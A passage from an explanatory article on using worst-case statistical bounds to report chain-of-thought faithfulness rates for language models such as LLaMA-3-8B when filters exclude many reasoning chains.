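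For LLaMA-3-8B, the standard error is 3.1 points at the lower bound and 3.3 at the upper bound. Accounting for sampling error widens its range from 33.0–49.6% to 27.9–55.0%, and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 49.6–72.6% to 44.1–77.4%. The two models already tied in the worst case for the 230 questions, so with sampling error included, either could have the higher rate in the larger pool.

Testing more questions would reduce only the sampling error. With 23,000 questions and the same proportions, LLaMA-3-8B's interval would still run from about 32.5% to 50.1%.

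### Are the ranges too wide to use?

The objection is old. According to Manski, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for survey non-response in 1954. Cochran later played it down because the resulting values were too large to be useful.

Worst-case bounds are wide when a filter removes most of the cases. More than 94% of the people UK Biobank invited did not join, so a worst-case range for an outcome known only for volunteers would be more than 94 percentage points wide. Zaman and Srivastava found a 77% pass rate for Llama-3-8B, but of the 2,503 chains that had failed the hint test, only 122 were eligible, and 94 of those passed. If the excluded chains could be scored, the rate over all 2,503 could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

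Such a range is still worth reporting, because readers might otherwise apply the 77% to the other chains. Manski argues that researchers who get a wide range should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like. He criticises those who instead switch to a question with a precise answer but less practical relevance. People who disagree about which assumptions are reasonable can still agree on the worst-case range, and then see how much each added assumption narrows it.

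The agreement filter usually removes far fewer questions. On ARC-Challenge the ranges are 9 to 23 points wide, which is narrow enough to settle some comparisons but not others.

Some readers will still want a single estimate. *Evaluating the maximum MSE of mean estimators with missing data* (Manski and Tabord-Meehan, 2017) provides software that calculates the largest expected squared error such an estimate could have. Ignoring sampling error, the estimate with the smallest maximum error is the midpoint of the worst-case range. For LLaMA-3-8B the midpoint is 41.3%, which cannot be wrong by more than 8.3 points, while the filtered rate of 39.6% could be 10 points too low. Using the midpoint means guessing that half of the excluded chains are faithful, so a researcher who reports it should also give the range.

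If a measure is defined for every question, scoring some of the excluded questions narrows the range of possible rates by a predictable amount. For example, running the mistake test on 19 of LLaMA-3-8B's 38 excluded chains would halve the width of the model's range, from 16.5 points to 8.3, whatever the scores were.
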